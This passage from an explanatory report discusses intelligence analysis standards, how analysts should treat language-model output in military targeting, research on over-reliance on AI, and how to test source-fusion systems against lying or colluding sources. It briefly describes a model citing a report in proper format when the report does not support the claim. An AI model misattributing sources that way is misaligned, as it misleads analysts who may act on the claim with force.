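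Under Directive 203, the claim about the ship's cargo should have appeared as a judgement. Under Directive 206, a citation should have led to the manifest. Directive 203 also lists the age of information among the factors that affect its quality, so applying it would have drawn attention to the age of the Minab images. But both directives are mainly for finished analytic products. A target database is not one, and an urgent report from a military command may not be either.

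Directive 203 also defines words of probability as percentage ranges. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts may also state whether their confidence is high, moderate or low, but not in the same sentence as the probability, because readers tend to confuse the two. Subjective logic makes a similar distinction between projected probability and uncertainty.

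Both directives are older than the language models analysts now use, so analysts have to work out for themselves how to apply the directives to these models. A model can also cite a report in the correct format when the report does not support the claim, which defeats the purpose of a sourcing rule. Similarly, an officer using the Admiralty code could rate the Pacific command B for reliability, but neither of the code's scales has a place to record that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest.

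The Pentagon's main AI initiative of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", has concentrated on access and speed. Released in January, it aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Several officials told CNN, according to The Jerusalem Post, that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A reader therefore cannot assume that a report without a notice about AI was produced without AI.

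### A procedure for handling AI output

The following procedure applies the same principles to work done with a model's help. Suppose a ship's manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps, and a model concludes that the ship is carrying parts for a uranium enrichment plant.

1. **Record the model as a processing step.** The analyst stores its name and version, the instructions, the documents it used and its unedited answer. The model is not a witness, because it has not seen the cargo.
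2. **Separate the claims.** The analyst splits the answer into single statements and marks each as an observation, a report from someone else or an inference.
3. **Trace each claim to a collected item.** A collected item is something like a document, an image or an intercepted message. The analyst opens the item and checks that it supports the claim.
4. **Look for independent corroboration.** The amount needed depends on what will happen if the claim is wrong.
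5. **Write down the remaining uncertainty.** The markings from step 2 stay attached when anyone shortens, reformats or forwards the report.
6. **Have someone else check it.** This person starts when the planning starts, and has the authority to stop the operation.

After the third step, the analyst might have this list:

| Claim | Type | Collected item |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps | Observation of a document | The manifest |
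| The crates contain pumps | Report from the shipper | The manifest, which may be false |
| The pumps suit an enrichment plant | Inference by the model | None |
| The buyer works for a nuclear programme | Report from an intercepted message | The message, in the original language |
| The ship is carrying parts for an enrichment plant | Judgement | None of its own; depends on the other claims |

The list shows what to check next. An engineer could compare the pump's model number with a catalogue, which might settle the third claim in minutes. If the manifest gives no model number, there was no basis for the AI model's claim to be so specific.

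Treating the model as a processing step also changes how the probabilities combine. Suppose an informant is right 80 per cent of the time and a model summarises reports correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both the informant and the summary are right is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A program that treated the summary as a second source would raise the probability above 0.80. The summary can make the report easier to find and read without making the informant more reliable.

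The model can also make separate items less independent. If it reads both the manifest and the intercepted message, one misunderstanding may affect what it writes about each. Wang and colleagues' provenance measure would give the second report an independence of one-half, because the model is one of the two participants in each record. If a linguist read the message without the model's help, the report's independence would return to 1. A second model would help less, since different models often make the same mistakes.

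Step 4 should require more corroboration for actions that would do more harm if the inference is wrong. The model's inference alone could justify following the ship by satellite, which would do little harm. Before asking a port to inspect the cargo, the analyst should have the engineer's answer. Before boarding the ship by force, commanders should have evidence about the cargo from a separate origin, such as the pump maker's sales records or a witness at the port of loading.

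Waiting is also risky, because the cargo may reach its destination. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 56 kilometres in two hours, so commanders usually have time for a two-hour check and can work out by when they must decide. A building does not move, so staff can check it long before a war begins. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so for such targets commanders need to agree beforehand on what evidence will be enough.

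### Speed, coverage and over-reliance

There is a good case for using AI despite these risks. Analysts receive far more material than they can read, and a report that nobody reads has no effect, as happened with the 2019 note about Minab. Software that compared records across separate tools might have found that note. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for people to review. US officials also argue that they must not fall behind China or another adversary that makes decisions faster.

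Speed is less useful if the decisions are poor. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a related concern that AI in the systems that inform leaders' nuclear decisions may give them false confidence in what they see.

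Experiments have found both benefits and harms from AI advice. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. When the tasks suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12 per cent more of them, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better results. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. Current models can do much more, but users still have to work out which tasks are too hard for the model.

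Human review of the output is not always enough. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. This suggests that a model is safer for drafting a summary than for deciding what a ship is carrying. A human reviewer may also overrule a model that is right.

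People can also fail to notice what an automated system leaves out. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered, while those with an aid responded to 59 per cent of those it failed to alert them to. An analyst who relies on software to flag outdated targets might similarly assume that an entry without a flag is up to date.

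Experience with AI affects how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Giving AI to three million people could put many of them in the middle group, at least at first.

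Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations from the AI did, although participants liked the most effective designs least. In the ship case, the analyst could have read the manifest and written down what the goods might be before asking the chatbot. Doing this for every document would take up much of the time the chatbot saves, so it makes most sense for claims that could lead to the use of force.

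Reviewing targets also takes people. If each of the 1,000 targets on the first day needed a 20-minute check, the work would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. At two hours per target, it would take 250 people. A large military could manage that, particularly when it can check fixed sites months in advance, but the reviewers need training. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that in 2017 he could already barely fill such posts. If Maven really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, the military could train some of the other 1,980 to check targets.

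## Testing a fusion system before relying on it

Before relying on a fusion system, an organisation should test it on past questions whose answers are now known and compare its results with those of simpler methods. The test should use data from the sources the system will use in practice, because good results on other data often don't carry over.

### Three baselines

A buyer should ask for the system to be compared with three simpler methods. Comparing it with an unweighted vote shows whether weighting the sources helps. Comparing it with the best single source shows whether combining reports is worth the effort. Comparing it with a version that weights sources by trust but ignores whether they copy one another shows how much accounting for dependence improves the results.

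Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, made all three comparisons with 13 AI agents built on five language models. Six of the agents used Llama 3.2, and each of these was right less than half the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The method under test, BP-TD, estimates how reliable each agent is and gives agents that share a model about one vote between them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

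| Method | MMLU | School science (ARC-Challenge) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 62.4 | 84.7 | 65.0 |
| Weighting by trust alone | 51.3 | 84.9 | 56.6 |
| BP-TD | 71.6 | 87.9 | 58.6 |
| Best single agent | 82.3 | 90.5 | 80.1 |

On MMLU, BP-TD scores 20 points higher than weighting by trust alone, nine points higher than the vote and 11 points lower than the best agent. A vendor who showed only the first comparison would badly mislead buyers. Weighting by trust alone did worse than the vote because the six weak agents agreed with one another, which earned them high ratings.

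Finding the best agent requires checked answers. The figures in the table used half of the questions to find it, but the agent chosen with only 20 checked questions still beat every combining method on these three tests. On a fourth test almost every agent was right, and all the methods scored between 96 and 98 per cent. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) similarly reports that, in simulations where a plain vote was already the best possible method, nearly all the others did equally well. A useful test therefore needs plenty of questions on which the sources disagree.

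*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) compared 12 methods with a simple vote on five real datasets. Picking the best method for each dataset after seeing the results raised precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, by an average of only 3.2 percentage points over the vote. No method was best on all five datasets. ACCU, which looks for copying between sources, had a precision of 91 per cent on flight data, compared with 82 per cent for the vote, but only 52 per cent on weather data, compared with 63 per cent for the vote.

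A perfect score can also come from a poor test. On data about book authors, one method had perfect precision and accepted every true claim, but scored zero for rejecting false ones. These scores are possible together only if its version of the data contained no false claims, so accepting every claim would have earned the same scores.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Most fusion systems give probabilities, so counting right answers is not enough. A system is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. The *Brier score* measures the error in its probabilities:

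Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a system that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The research agency of the US intelligence community used Brier scores to judge the forecasting tournaments it funded between 2011 and 2015, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*.

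In the bridge example, Bayes' rule gave a 52 per cent chance of "passable" with the four accounts counted separately and 8 per cent with the accounts counted as one source. Their scores would be:

| Forecast that the bridge is passable | Score if it is impassable | Score if it is passable |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 8% | 0.006 | 0.85 |

MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. A forecast that is 0.1 away from the true probability worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, so small differences in score can matter.

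The score also splits into parts that show what is wrong with a system. Suppose it makes 100 forecasts about bridges. For 50 of them it says 90 per cent, and 40 of those bridges turn out to be passable. For the other 50 it says 20 per cent, and ten are passable. Then:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution
0.165 = 0.250 + 0.005 − 0.090

Uncertainty depends only on how often bridges are passable, here half the time. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often bridges were in fact passable. That gap is 0.1 for the first 50 forecasts and zero for the rest. Resolution measures how well the system separates passable bridges from impassable ones. Replacing "90 per cent" with "80 per cent" would remove the calibration error but improve the score only to 0.160, so a bigger improvement would have to come from better resolution.

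A system can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If bridges are passable nine days in ten, someone who says "90 per cent" every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling good days from bad. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.09. A system that scored 0.10 on the same days would look good beside the 0.25 from always saying "50 per cent", but would be worse than always saying "90 per cent".

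Buyers also need to check which scale a vendor uses. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a scale from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, adding the squared errors for both answers doubles the score, so the 52 per cent forecast would get 0.54 instead of 0.27.

### How many cases are enough

One bridge is not enough to tell which forecast was better. Even if the 8 per cent forecast is exactly right, the bridge will be passable about one time in twelve, and the 52 per cent forecast will then score better.

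A worse forecaster can outscore a better one by luck, even over many questions. MacKay considers events that each have a 50 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster gives the correct probability and the other is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster has a 16 per cent chance of getting the better score over 100 questions and a 2 per cent chance over 400.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out how many cases a comparison needs. If two sets of forecasts typically differ by 0.15 and the events are about as likely as not,

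number of cases = 0.139 / (true difference in Brier score)²

| True difference in Brier score | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |

With that many cases, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that does not exist. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so three hundred reports about one flooded valley in one week might count as only a handful of cases.

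Both systems should answer the same questions so that the reviewer can compare them question by question. If one system is slightly better on every question, the differences will show it clearly, while separate margins of error for the two averages might hide it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a test in which the reviewer shifts the differences so that they average zero, draws 10,000 random samples from them, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

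When the number of questions is fixed, a reviewer can use the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) to find the smallest difference the test could detect. In Berti-Equille's study, BP-TD's three-point lead over the vote on 160 school science questions was not statistically significant.

### Finding the breaking point

Good average results do not show how a system behaves under attack. A reviewer should increase the share of lying sources, the amount of copying and the delay before the truth is known, in small steps, and record accuracy at each step. The system breaks down when it becomes less accurate than the best baseline, which can happen well before it is wrong more often than right.

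Suppose nine sources answer a yes-or-no question and the system takes a majority vote. Honest sources are right 80 per cent of the time, and the liars all give the false answer. In the last column, three of the honest sources always repeat the same answer. The vote is then right this often:

| Liars among the nine | Honest sources independent | Three honest sources repeat one another |
|---|---|---|
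| 0 | 98% | 93% |
| 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 85% | 78% |
| 3 | 66% | 72% |
| 4 | 33% | 51% |

A single honest source is right 80 per cent of the time. Without copying, the vote falls below that level at three liars, although it is still usually right. With copying, it does so at two. A reviewer who tested the two problems separately would miss this, because the vote copes with two liars alone or with the copying alone. (With three or more liars, copying improves the vote, since fewer separate sources have to be right, but by then one honest source would do better.)

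In their 2015 test of DRIL, Etuk and colleagues varied the share of untrustworthy sources from 0 to 90 per cent but kept the degree of copying fixed, so their results do not show how DRIL would perform with more or less copying.

The longer it takes to check reports, the more damage a failing source can do. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the trust score of a source that has been right 25 times in a row falls below 0.5 after seven errors. If the result of each check arrives 30 reports late, the source will have sent 37 false reports by the time its score falls that low.

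The test should also include sources that give the same false answers and hide their connections. Berti-Equille added agents that all gave the same wrong answer to the school science questions. BP-TD's accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent when it was told that these agents shared a model. When the agents hid this and the program had to group them by their answers, its accuracy fell to about 72 per cent. A version that looked for shared errors reached only 46 per cent, because the false majority determined which answers counted as errors.

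Good sources can form groups too. When Berti-Equille added ten near-copies of the strongest agent, the accuracy of voting on MMLU rose from 61 to 81 per cent, while BP-TD stayed at 71 to 72 per cent because it discounted the copies. A test that includes only copies of bad sources would make discounting look safer than it is. Without checked answers, neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish copies of good sources from copies of bad ones.

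The reviewer should plot the system's confidence beside its accuracy at every step. If confidence rises while accuracy falls, as happened in Wang and colleagues' simpler systems when attackers became the majority, users will get no warning.

### Simulations and real data

Simulations make these tests easy to run, because the researcher decides what is true. But the researcher can also build a simulation that suits the method being tested. The DRIL test, for example, suited DRIL because it used ready-made groups of sources. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) notes that researchers were still creating their own simulations to produce the conditions for which they had designed their models. Three competitions between 2006 and 2008 used a shared test environment called ART, but it mainly tested defences against biased referees.

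A fusion method that beats voting in simulation can do much worse than voting with real sources. On 13 simulated agents with independent errors, Berti-Equille found that Dawid and Skene's method was right 99.2 per cent of the time, against 97.8 per cent for voting. On MMLU, with real agents that shared models, the same program scored 50.0 per cent, against 62.4 per cent for voting.

Extending an experiment from 2013, Cerutti and colleagues used a simulation to compare their new subjective-logic operators with Jøsang's. They built random networks of 50 agents, each with a fixed probability of answering truthfully. Every agent first questioned its neighbours between 2 and 29 times and formed opinions about them. One agent then explored the network by asking those it knew about the others, discounting their answers and fusing the results. The researchers measured how far its final opinions were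 from the true probabilities:

| | Jøsang's operators | Best new operators |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in projected probability | 0.144 | 0.141 |
| Median distance between whole opinions | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Cerutti and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 5 and 56 per cent, based on ranks rather than the sizes of errors. The median error in probability fell by only about 2 per cent. The second measure treats an opinion with no uncertainty as ideal, so it favours operators that leave less uncertainty even if their probabilities are no better. The other three new discounting operators did worse than Jøsang's on projected probability. Liars in the simulation gave random opinions and never colluded, and the researchers left tests on real data for later.

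In 2015 Jøsang and colleagues called the lack of a benchmark a fundamental problem for models of trust discounting. Real datasets exist for the related task of combining answers, including those in Waguih and Berti-Équille's study, which cover books, flights, weather, city populations and biographies. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) uses three datasets with known answers, two of which include questions with several correct values, such as a book's list of authors. Berti-Équille has released the agents' answers and the model behind each agent. These datasets record each source's answers but not how far one party trusted another's recommendation, so they cannot show which discounting rule is best.

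The "known" answers in such datasets also need checking. In the 2014 study, they covered 100 of 1,263 books and less than 0.1 per cent of the biographical data. For the weather data, they came from a single website, and the researchers questioned its authority after seeing the results.

### Slow and selective feedback

Once a system is in use, its own advice affects which reports people check. Suppose a source has sent 100 reports about bridges. Convoys have tested all the "passable" reports, but people have checked only four of the "down" ones:

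| Report | Number sent | Actually right | Checked | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Passable" | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| "Down" | 50 | 25 | 4 | 2 |

The source is right 70 per cent of the time, but its checked record of 47 right and seven wrong gives an expected reliability of 48/56, or 0.86. An analyst who used that figure would strongly trust the next "down" report, although such reports are right only half the time.

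Separate records for the two kinds of report give 0.88 for "passable" and 0.50 for "down", with an uncertainty of one-third for "down". If the four checks were a random sample, the analyst could also count each one as 12.5 reports, which brings the overall figure back to 70 per cent. Four checks are too few to rely on, so the organisation should regularly send a drone to check randomly chosen bridges that sources report as down.

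A filter that shuts out low-rated newcomers can also permanently exclude a reliable source after one early mistake. A source that is right 80 per cent of the time has a one in five chance of getting its first report wrong, which lowers its estimated reliability from 0.50 to 0.33. A cut-off at 0.50 then excludes the source, so its later reports can't raise the estimate. An overrated source, by contrast, stays in use, so its errors are eventually detected.

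Slow feedback makes a source look too reliable if true reports are easier to confirm than false ones are to disprove. Suppose a source has sent 60 true reports and 40 false ones, and investigators have so far confirmed half of the true ones but exposed only a tenth of the false ones. Its record shows 30 right and four wrong, a success rate of 88 per cent instead of 60. A system should show how many of a source's reports are still unresolved and not count them as correct.

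### Warning signs in operation

Sources can change after an organisation has bought a system, so its operators need to keep testing. They should investigate if they notice any of the following:

- A few sources have most of the weight. Operators can calculate the effective number of sources as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). If one source has a weight of 9 and nine others have a weight of 1 each, the effective number is 3.6.
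- Uncertainty shrinks as copies arrive. To test for this, operators can enter the same report twice under different names in a spare copy of the system. The second entry should change almost nothing.
- Events that the system calls 90 per cent likely happen much less often than that.
- Trust in a group of sources keeps rising, although nobody has compared their answers with outside facts.
- Many answers change when operators remove one source, alter the starting values or simply run the program again. Waguih and Berti-Équille found that two of their methods gave unstable results from run to run.
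- Nearly all the checked reports come from sources that the system already trusts, or recommend the same action.
- Several new sources appear together and agree on a question with high stakes.
- An unweighted vote or the best single source starts to beat the system on newly checked questions.
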